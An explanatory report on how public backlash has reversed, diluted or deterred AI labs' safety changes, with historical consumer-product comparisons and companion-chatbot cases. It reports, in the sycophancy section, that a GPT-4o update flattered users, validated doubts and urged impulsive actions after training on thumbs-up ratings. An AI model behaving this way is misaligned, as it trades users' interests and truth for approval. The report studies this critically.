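# Public backlash and AI labs' ability to make safety changes to their models

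## What is a safety change, and how can the public block one?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can change it for everyone at once. On 7 August 2025 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, made a new language model called GPT-5 the default and took the older GPT-4o away from most users. More than 700 million people had access to GPT-5, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you': Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers* (2025). Thousands of users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers.

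A *safety change* is a change to a model's behaviour or availability that a company makes at least partly to reduce harm. *Backlash* is organised or widespread opposition to such a change, through complaints, petitions, cancelled subscriptions or protest. A *concession* is anything the company gives the objectors, from a promise to a full reversal. A concession may leave the harmful behaviour in place.

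### How a lab changes what a model does

Labs have six main ways to alter a chatbot's behaviour. Users notice some of them far more than others.

Further training is the deepest kind of change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Users see little of this. GPT-4o went through five major updates in about a year under the same name, and OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update because it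 expected the effect to be subtle. When that update went wrong, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the previous version. Removing an update's fault while keeping its improvements takes longer because it requires new training.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Rewriting it needs no training and takes effect almost immediately. OpenAI edited the prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 as a stopgap before the full rollback. Users learn of such edits if the company chooses to tell them. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed a prompt change that made one model more conversational.

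A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Users notice a filter whenever it acts because they get a refusal, and the company can loosen it by moving a threshold. Filters irritate people largely because dangerous messages are rare, so even a fairly accurate filter can flag far more harmless messages than dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical detector that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag roughly 10,000 harmless messages. About 99 in every 100 alarms would then be *false positives*, harmless messages that the system treats as dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem and compared it to screening for a rare disease.

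*Safety routing* relies on the same kind of detection. It sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user chose, and the conversation continues. OpenAI announced its plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and was testing the system by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", so people who did not ask could easily miss it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn routing off, and one of them complained of "secret safety routers". OpenAI can easily end routing because it changes neither model.

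Regular users soon notice a new default model, especially if the old one disappears from the menu. Defaults have a large effect because many people never change them. Willison observed that many users had stayed on GPT-4o for a year and missed out on more capable models. The company can undo the change by putting the old model back in the menu.

*Retirement* means withdrawing a model from a product or from developers' access. The retired model still exists. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but continued to offer it to developers through its API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI gives developers advance notice of retirements under the policy in its *Deprecations*.

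None of the six is technically hard to undo as long as the company keeps the old version, so a company facing a protest can rarely claim that it can't reverse the change.

### Sycophancy, and why people like it

The April 2025 update is the best-documented case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". More seriously than flattering people, the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

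OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes reward agreement, and the company believed that this signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. A thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone when they read it, so an answer that praises a bad business plan can still earn one.

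The tests before launch had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Other users then complained that the model was too flattering, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. Public complaints therefore helped bring about a safety change in April, though they worked against another four months later.

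It is hard to tell how much people like the flattery itself, because it tends to come with warmth. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations to AI developers, had people compare GPT-4o and GPT-5. It described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, but that overall preference doesn't show whether they liked its warmth or its flattery. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently. If that is right, a lab could remove the flattery, keep the friendliness and avoid much of the anger. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in believing this, because its customers are asking for a friendlier product.

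### Telling a safety change from an ordinary one

Companies rarely act from one motive. A company could retire a model for safety, but also because running fewer models saves money, a shorter list of models confuses fewer people, or withdrawing a model involved in lawsuits may limit liability. How the company labels the change is therefore weak evidence of its reasons.

A workable test for a safety change is to examine what the company said, what it knew, and how the change affected harmful behaviour. The company's statements and knowledge are evidence of its motive, while the effect mainly helps show whether the stated motive is a pretext. A sincere attempt to reduce harm is still a safety change if it fails, but when a company cites safety for a change that saves it money and leaves the harmful behaviour untouched, the stated reason deserves suspicion.

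The August 2025 replacement of GPT-4o meets the motive test for a safety change. OpenAI described GPT-5 at launch as "less effusively agreeable", according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). Three days earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Simplicity also favored the replacement, since GPT-5 chose the underlying model automatically and users no longer needed a menu that Willison called notoriously bad.

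The safety gain from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 is less certain than OpenAI's best-known figures suggest. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers for the company from difficult conversations about mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But they rated GPT-5's October 2025 version. In OpenAI's automated tests, which used deliberately hard cases, that version complied with the desired behaviour on mental health 92% of the time, against 27% for the mid-August version. On emotional reliance, the scores were 97% and 50%. Much of the gain the clinicians measured may therefore have come from later training, and their comparison cannot show how much safer users became when GPT-4o was removed. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

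It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 meets the first part of the test. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. It gave no safety reason. But *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision, who said officials told internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI faces claims from victims' lawyers, so it had an obvious reason not to call the model dangerous, but whether that explains its silence is a guess. The retirement also moved the remaining users to successors of the model that the clinicians had preferred. On balance it counts as a safety change, though the evidence of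 motive comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI retired o4-mini in the same announcement, and no comparable evidence suggests that harm played any part in that decision.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people have two basic responses when a product or organisation gets worse. They can leave (*exit*), or stay and complain in the hope of changing it (*voice*).

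Suppose a novelist pays $20 a month for a chatbot that comments on drafts. After an update, the chatbot stops praising every chapter and starts pointing out faults. The novelist can cancel and try a rival, or stay, write to the company and sign a petition. If the novelist cancels, the company loses $20 a month without learning why. If the novelist complains, the company learns the reason but can ignore it unless it thinks the novelist might leave. Leaving is harder if the novelist has spent a year teaching the chatbot the plot of a long series, so the novelist is then more likely to complain than to cancel.

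*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews studies of social media protests in which users were more likely to protest collectively when a platform made decisions on its own, gave them few real channels for complaint and had become hard to leave. All three conditions can hold for a chatbot that people have built into their work or private lives.

Hirschman's scheme starts from a product in decline, so it needs care when applied to a change meant to reduce harm. The novelist's chatbot may have become more useful while becoming less pleasant. Cancellations and petitions look the same whether or not the product has declined. The people a sycophantic model harms may be among those who enjoy it most, and they have no reason to complain until someone takes it away.

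### Reversing, diluting and deterring

Backlash can reverse a safety change, as it did when GPT-4o returned, or weaken it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that, soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI responded to complaints of coldness by making the model use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. If those tests were sound, the backlash changed the model's tone without weakening the safety change. But telling people that their questions are good is at least close to flattery, and outsiders had only OpenAI's word for what counted as flattery.

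The third possibility is that a lab expects trouble and never makes the change. Text watermarking is the clearest candidate. As a model writes, it repeatedly chooses between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". A watermark uses a secret key to make those choices in a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can detect, which would help a teacher spot an essay that a chatbot wrote. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*, OpenAI had a tool that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and reportedly ready for release, but the company had argued over it for two years. One of the main worries was that it would drive users away.

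Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people around the world favored an AI-text detection tool by four to one. But in the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

OpenAI publicly gave different reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that anyone could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translation system, and that marking could stigmatise people who write in English as a second language. Both objections are real. The company did not mention losing users, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration weighed.

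Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers in its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its future models would watermark text worldwide. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU that October, according to an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). This fits the survey rather well, since users cannot escape a watermark by switching to a rival that must use one too. It does not prove that fear of losing users caused the earlier delay, because a legal duty would have ended the delay whatever its cause.

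Outsiders know about the surveys only because internal documents reached a newspaper. Even when there is a leak, they can easily misread why a lab abandoned an idea. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the suggestion lapsed for months, according to employees quoted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By their account, it lapsed because some colleagues thought the study behind it was too small and poorly designed, not because OpenAI feared how users would react. Until OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, outsiders could not tell which of these reasons had stalled the proposal.

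The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Reversals make the news, but people notice dilution only if they compare the product before and after, and they usually learn of deterrence only through a leak. Safety changes that users accept without complaint also get little attention. Counting famous reversals will exaggerate how often protest defeats the changes that labs attempt, and will miss every change that labs abandoned before attempting it.

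## What happened when ordinary products were made safer against buyers' wishes?

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know how most disputes over them will end. Older products have longer histories, and researchers have sometimes later checked whether the harm was real. This section covers four American cases: a car that would not start until people buckled up, a sweetener that caused cancer in rats, a phone that would have checked its owner's photos for child abuse, and a social network that banned adult content. Regulators imposed the changes to cars and sweeteners, while Apple and Tumblr decided on their own. In each case the objectors got at least some of what they wanted, though they were not always right.

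### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s most Americans didn't wear the seat belts in their cars, and more than 56,000 people died on the country's roads in 1973. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted airbags, which protect people without their having to do anything, but carmakers said they needed more time. From January 1972 NHTSA accepted a buzzer and a warning light instead, which barely increased belt use. According to a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drivers wore belts 18% of the time in cars with the buzzer and 16% of the time in cars without it.

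NHTSA's next stopgap was the *ignition interlock*, which it required on 1974 models from 15 August 1973. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a sensor detected when someone sat down in a front seat, and the engine would start only if that person then fastened the belt. The order mattered because drivers had been defeating the buzzer by keeping the belt buckled behind the seat.

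The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded before the interlock rule, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no system, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with an interlock, and the difference between buzzer and interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop the interlock, arguing that an unreliable device would anger their customers, but NHTSA replied that this was speculation.

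The carmakers turned out to be right. They'd had only about six months' notice, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, and the seat sensors could register a bag of groceries as a passenger and keep the car from starting. The override button sometimes failed too. By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% were hostile. People called it cumbersome and an infringement of their rights, and many got rid of it. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, in *Auto Seat Belts*, counted herself among the 41% of 1974-model drivers who, by an IIHS estimate, had found a way round the system.

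The interlock still got more people to buckle up. A study at 138 roadside sites found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars, against 28% in 1973 cars, and an NHTSA survey in 19 cities put the 1974 figure at about 67%. Part of the increase may have come from the belts themselves, because the 1974 standard also brought a joined lap and shoulder belt that let the wearer move. The gain shrank as more owners disconnected the interlock.

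The House voted 339 to 49 against the interlock in August 1974, a result that Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed to the volume and vehemence of letters from constituents. The Senate followed in September by 64 to 21. The heads of General Motors and Ford had also called for ending the requirement. President Gerald Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an unacceptable intrusion by government, then urged Americans to wear their belts anyway. NHTSA deleted the requirement on 29 October 1974, after a little over 14 months, according to a letter from its official R. B. Dyson (1975), *FMVSS Interpretation*.

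U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-492* (1974) went well beyond the device that people hated. It also stopped NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that ran for more than eight seconds, which might have served as a compromise, and it let Congress veto a future airbag requirement. NHTSA then settled for a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers watched rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, against 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Congress had replaced a device that roughly doubled belt use with a reminder that had no measurable effect.

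The objectors had a fair case against the interlock but little reason to oppose belts, which cut a car driver's risk of dying in a crash by about 48%, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). In August 1974 the agency estimated that interlocks in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year. That December, after the ban, it estimated that belts with a simple reminder would prevent 2,700. The difference is not a reliable measure of the ban's effect, because NHTSA had changed its assumptions in between and was arguing for airbags both times. But interlocks would probably have prevented many more deaths than reminders, at least if owners had left them connected.

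The fight also complicated work on airbag rules for the next ten years, according to IIHS. Belt use still rose, from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002, largely because states passed belt laws and the police enforced them, according to the National Academies. Carmakers lobbied hard for those laws because the government had offered to drop its requirement for airbags or automatic belts if enough states passed them. Americans came to accept fines for not buckling up after rejecting a machine that made them do it, which suggests that people who resist one method of preventing a harm may later accept another.

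The short revolt over one model year's cars shaped the law for half a century, long after public opinion had recovered. NHTSA did not issue a rule strengthening its 1974 minimum warning for drivers until January 2025. By then, manufacturers had voluntarily given nearly all new cars a warning that sounded for 90 seconds or more, and buyers had accepted it. NHTSA planned for the new front-seat warning to start in September 2026, but after carmakers asked for more time, an interim rule of the same title (2026) delayed it until September 2028. The U.S. Code still has a provision against requiring interlocks.

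### Saccharin

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban saccharin, the sweetener in American diet drinks, after a Canadian study found bladder cancer in rats that ate large amounts of it. The agency had little choice because the Delaney clause, a 1958 amendment, forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The FDA also thought the danger to people was real. It expected saccharin to cause about 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year, according to Bob Park (1977), in *Sack Saccharin*.

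Buyers couldn't switch to another approved artificial sweetener, because the FDA had banned saccharin's rival, cyclamate, in 1969. The Harvard Crimson's *FDA Officially Bans Saccharin as Food* named diabetics and people trying to lose weight as saccharin's main users. Time described shoppers emptying supermarket shelves, and one Houston grocer took a call from a man who wanted 1,000 cases of Sweet'N Low. In some congressional offices, saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and phone calls. Much of the anger was about the dose given to the test rats, and one congressman proposed a label warning that saccharin was "dangerous to your rats' health". A person would have had to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to match that dose.

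The 800-can argument was weaker than it sounded. The FDA estimated 1,200 cases a year in a country of about 220 million people, or roughly one case for every 2,600 people over a 70-year life. A hazard that small would probably produce no tumours in a few hundred rats given human-sized doses, so toxicologists raise the dose to make a rare effect visible. High doses can't show whether the chemical also causes cancer at low doses, or whether it affects people the same way it affects rats. By the time of Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984), four independent experiments had found cancer in rats, and the dispute was about those two uncertainties.

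The FDA explained this poorly. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who supported the ban, complained that officials had told the public about one Canadian study, 800 bottles a day and a law that left them no choice. He suspected them of wanting to discredit the Delaney clause. He also blamed the soft drink and food companies, which were lobbying hard against it. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Linda Cummings, 1984) attributes Congress's intervention to both public outcry and industry pressure.

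The FDA partly backed down within weeks, offering in April to let people buy saccharin as tablets or powder while keeping it out of prepared food and drink, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. That would have let diabetics sweeten their coffee but did nothing for people who drank diet cola, and more than 100 members of Congress were soon backing bills to reverse the decision. In November, U.S. Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) suspended the FDA's power to restrict saccharin on the existing evidence for 18 months, ordered further studies, and required a label stating that saccharin causes cancer in laboratory animals. Congress kept renewing the moratorium, so the ban never took effect, and laws passed in 1996 and 2000 removed the warnings.

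Later research supported the objectors. Researchers found that very high doses of saccharin caused the tumours by forming crystals in rats' urine that injure the bladder. These crystals don't form in human urine. The US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and the Environmental Protection Agency later agreed that it wasn't hazardous, as Reason's *Saccharin Saga* reported.

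The dieters of 1977 were therefore right before anyone had the evidence to show it. The FDA's decision wasn't foolish, since it had a real finding and a legal duty to act on it. If its estimate had been correct, each year of the moratorium would have led to about 1,200 cases of cancer. Still, the compromise was sensible for an uncertain harm, because people kept the product and learned of the risk while scientists got time to measure it.

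### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The device would reduce each photo to a numerical fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of images that child-protection groups had identified. After about 30 matches, Apple's reviewers would look at the images and report any confirmed abuse to the authorities. Other companies scanned photos after customers uploaded them, while Apple proposed to do part of the work on the customer's own device. Apple did not address that difference when it first defended the plan, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Abandons Plan To Check iOS Devices For Child Abuse Images*.

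Someone with no such images would have noticed nothing, unlike a driver whose car won't start. Critics worried instead about what the system made possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it a backdoor that would help authoritarian governments. A phone that can compare photos with a list of child abuse images can compare them with any other list, and a government could demand that Apple add pictures of a banned protest. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but keeping that promise would depend on its ability to defy the governments of countries where it sells phones. Fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, set out the technical objections that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Some of Apple's own employees had also quietly joined the criticism, according to Cult of Mac.

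Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021, about four weeks after announcing it, and told Wired in December 2022 that it had abandoned it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). It also introduced fully encrypted iCloud backups, which the critics had wanted for years. CADE's *Apple will not scan iCloud photos for CSAM* describes the company's new focus as Communication Safety, a child safety feature that parents can turn on. But that feature deals with nudity in the messages children send and receive, and does little about adults who store images of abuse, the harm Apple had set out to reduce.

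Apple gave no detailed reasons until August 2023, when a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative demanded them, according to Michael Tsai's *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, said that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). Apple's critics had made similar arguments two years earlier and may have persuaded the company. But Apple also sells its phones partly on privacy, so it had a commercial reason to drop scanning too, and we can't tell from its explanation which mattered more.

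The critics' objection was sound, but accepting it probably left some abuse undiscovered. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material from American companies, received 267 from Apple in 2023 and about 1.47 million from Google. Apple's count is low because it does little to look for such material, so it doesn't measure how much its customers store. The harm fell on the children in the images, who had no way to take part in the argument.

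### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Tumblr, a blogging network then owned by the telecoms company Verizon, announced on 3 December 2018 that it would ban most nudity and sexual imagery two weeks later. In November, Apple had removed Tumblr's app from the App Store after child sexual abuse material got past the site's filters. Tumblr already prohibited such material, but the new ban also removed much lawful content, which made the site easier to police and more attractive to advertisers. The ban counts as a safety change, though Tumblr may have wanted to stay in the App Store as much as it wanted to protect children.

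Artists, sex workers and LGBT users lost the most, as many of them had found a community on Tumblr that they couldn't easily find elsewhere. They complained about both the rule and the software that enforced it, which flagged many harmless pictures. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition, but Tumblr went ahead with the rule.

Many users left Tumblr after it banned adult content in December 2018. SimilarWeb estimated that visits fell 29%, from 521 million that month to 370 million in February 2019. In August 2019, Verizon sold the site to Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, reportedly for less than $3 million. Yahoo had bought it for $1.1 billion in 2013 but had already written off about $700 million of its value in 2016, so the ban can't explain all of the collapse, though people often blame it.

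Tumblr's new owner, Automattic, relaxed the rule on 1 November 2022, allowing nudity again but still banning explicit depictions of sex. Earlier that year, Tumblr had settled with New York City's Commission on Human Rights, which was investigating whether the ban had affected LGBT users more than others, and had agreed to revise its appeals process and train its moderators. Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, said that app stores and payment companies made it impossible to restore the old policy in full. The original protest may have kept attention on the issue, but it is hard to credit it with a concession that came almost four years later, after a change of owner and a legal settlement.

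There is little evidence on whether the ban reduced the abuse material. Even if the amount on Tumblr fell, people might just have moved it to another site.

### Comparing the cases

The best-known consumer revolt, against New Coke, was about taste rather than safety. On 23 April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter recipe that had beaten the old one in nearly 200,000 taste tests. By June the company was taking about 1,500 calls a day, up from 400, and on 11 July it brought the original back. The tests had measured which drink people liked in a sip, not how they would feel about losing the old one. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update, which relied on whether users liked the answers, had a similar gap. The revolt also shows that a strong protest doesn't necessarily mean much is at stake, because people can be as furious about a flavour as about a threat to their liberty.

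| Case | Main objectors | Concession | Time to concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Drivers, carmakers | Congress banned the requirement; an eight-second reminder replaced it | 14 months from the start of the rule |
| Saccharin | Dieters, diabetics, drinks industry | Partial exemption, then a moratorium with a warning label | 1 month, then 8 months |
| Apple's photo scanning | Security experts, privacy groups, some employees | Delay, then full withdrawal and stronger encryption | 4 weeks, then 16 months |
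| Tumblr's adult-content ban | Artists, sex workers, LGBT users | Nudity allowed again, explicit sex still banned | Almost 4 years |
| New Coke (no safety motive) | Regular drinkers | Original recipe restored | 79 days |

Ordinary buyers seem to join a dispute when they feel the burden every day. Drivers had to deal with the interlock each time they started the car, and dieters would have missed saccharin at most meals. But Apple delayed its scanning plan faster than Congress acted on either, even though hardly any customer would have noticed the scanning. A protest can therefore succeed without thousands of annoyed customers if a small group has expertise and the attention of the press.

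The lack of a good substitute also affected how people responded. A driver who wanted a new car without an interlock couldn't buy one, and a diabetic couldn't switch to another artificial sweetener. Because they couldn't leave (what Hirschman calls "exit"), people complained ("voice"). Some also stockpiled the sweetener, and many drivers disconnected the interlock's wires. Tumblr's users could leave, and many did, which reduced the company's traffic but also removed the people most likely to keep complaining.

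Whether a change lasted probably depended most on who imposed it. NHTSA and the FDA answered to a Congress that voters could pressure, and the industries they regulated were glad to see them lose. Apple and Coca-Cola could reverse their own changes without anyone's permission. Tumblr depended on Apple's App Store, so giving in to its users could have hurt it more than ignoring them. An AI lab that alters its own chatbot is usually closer to Coca-Cola's position than to Tumblr's, because often no outsider can force it to keep the change. A legal duty changes that, as the European watermarking rule now does for labs that sell in Europe.

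Four cases can't show how often protest succeeds, especially when all of them are American and they are famous partly because the objectors won. Child-resistant medicine caps have irritated people daily since the 1970s and are still in use, but nobody includes them in lists of consumer revolts. Estimating the odds would take something like the statistical research on boycotts, which compares many campaigns. The cases are also a poor guide to what happens when the product is a companion that people confide in. They do show that neither public anger nor an official warning is enough to establish who is right. Drivers hated a device that got more of them to wear life-saving seat belts, and the FDA tried to ban a sweetener that turned out to be harmless.

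## What happened when companion chatbots were restricted?

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant, usually with a name and personality the user has chosen. People who talk to one for months may form a *relational attachment*, a bond in which they treat the model as someone they know. If the chatbot is then restricted, they may feel that they have lost a person rather than a product like saccharin.

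Replika, an American app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 and restored it for existing users about seven weeks later. Character.AI, a larger American service, ended free-form chat for under-18s in November 2025. In July 2026, China's biggest chatbot companies removed the characters their users had built, as a national rule on emotional dependence came into force. Of these services, only Replika is known to have restored what it removed.

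### Replika removes erotic roleplay, then restores it

According to Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a Reuters report from March 2023, Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. A subscription cost $69.99 a year, and one of the main things it offered was the option to designate the chatbot as a romantic partner. If every subscriber paid that price, the company took in about $17.5 million a year.

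In early February 2023 Italy's data protection agency ordered Replika to stop using Italians' personal data, which in practice barred it from the country. The agency cited media reports that the app gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to inappropriate sexual content. The order applied only to Italy, but around the same time Replika removed erotic roleplay for all users without telling them first. Chatbots that had taken part in sexual roleplay for years began to refuse it with a stock line about doing something they and the user were both comfortable with.

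Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said the removal had nothing to do with Italy or investor pressure, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. The timing makes that hard to fully accept. But the removal counts as a safety change whether her account is right or she was trying to satisfy a regulator worried about children.

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a chatbot called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. After the change, he called her "a shell of her former self". Another user said it felt as if the company had lobotomised his Replika. Butterworth found the isolation worst, because he could not easily tell the people around him what he was grieving for. On forums, users posted screenshots of their chatbots rejecting them, and many demanded the old version back.

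Users also complained that Replika had advertised a feature it then removed. Kuyda replied that the company had never promised adult content and that users had started having conversations the app wasn't built for. But she acknowledged that it had briefly run adverts for "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures, to accompany an experiment in which chatbots sent "hot selfies". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this brought in subscriptions. Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, so he may have had a reason to criticize Replika. Even so, Kuyda acknowledged enough to make the complaint fair. Someone who paid for a year in January and lost the feature in February had reason to be angry, however strong the safety argument for removing it.

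Late on 24 March, Kuyda announced on Facebook that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the older version, as Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported. Newer users did not get the option. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give people "their partners back exactly the way they were". She also promised a separate romance app, which the company would build with relationship experts and psychologists.

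The next day she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. She was counting within about a day of a Facebook post that many users wouldn't have seen, so the figure may understate how many wanted to. Even a small percentage of users could also matter to the company. If nearly all 2 million users were eligible, 2% would be 40,000 people, and if all of those were subscribers, they would make up 16% of the paying customers.

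The cut-off date made commercial sense, since it satisfied the people who were angry. It was an odd safety measure, because the Italian agency was worried about children and vulnerable adults, and a sign-up date doesn't show whether a user is either. Long-standing users were probably also the most likely to have become dependent on the chatbot. The date did stop the group with access from growing, which is the usual argument for letting existing customers keep an old product.

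The Italian agency still fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025 for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. An adults-only version with working age checks would have come closer to addressing the agency's concern about children than the worldwide removal did, and would have upset fewer paying adults.

The only evidence of harm before the change is the media reports that the agency cited, and there is no count of the children involved. There is plenty of evidence of distress afterwards. Researchers have compared users' posts from before and after the removal, but these posts show how people felt about losing the feature, not whether fewer children came across sexual content. The removal had mixed effects on Butterworth. On a forum he met a woman who was also mourning her chatbot, and they began writing to each other, so losing an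 artificial companion led to some human company. But when he heard that he could switch Lily Rose's old version back on, he did so that same night, at three in the morning.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to under-18s

Character.AI offers thousands of characters to talk to, many of them written by other users. It was restricted after the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. His family sued, and other families brought similar claims over suicide and self-harm. The company settled several of the cases in early 2026, so no court decided in those cases how far the chatbots had contributed.

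On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in steps. It also tightened its age checks. As substitutes for chat, teenagers could still make videos with characters, and a new format called Stories let them play through a story by picking from set choices. They could no longer type whatever they liked and get a personal answer, which is how teenagers come to confide in chatbots or fall in love with them.

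On Reddit, some teenagers were furious about the ban, others were disappointed but thought the company was right, and a few hoped it would end what they called an addiction. Forum posts can't show how common each view was, but it makes sense that some teenagers welcomed the ban. Someone who wants to stop and can't may be glad of a rule that applies to everyone, as some smokers are glad of a ban on smoking at work.

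It is harder to tell how well the ban has held through 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October and put its platform up for sale, along with users' accounts and chat histories. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The 2.1 million figure is a poor guide to how many minors still chat, because it could include accounts that teenagers stopped using when the ban began and probably misses many minors who had claimed to be adults.

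There is no sign in the terms of the sale that the company was relaxing its restrictions on minors. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no under-18 accounts or data will pass to the buyer, which bid more than $32 million for the platform. If the court approves the deal at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026, known minors will presumably lose their old accounts as well as the chat. Adults will keep their accounts, characters and histories.

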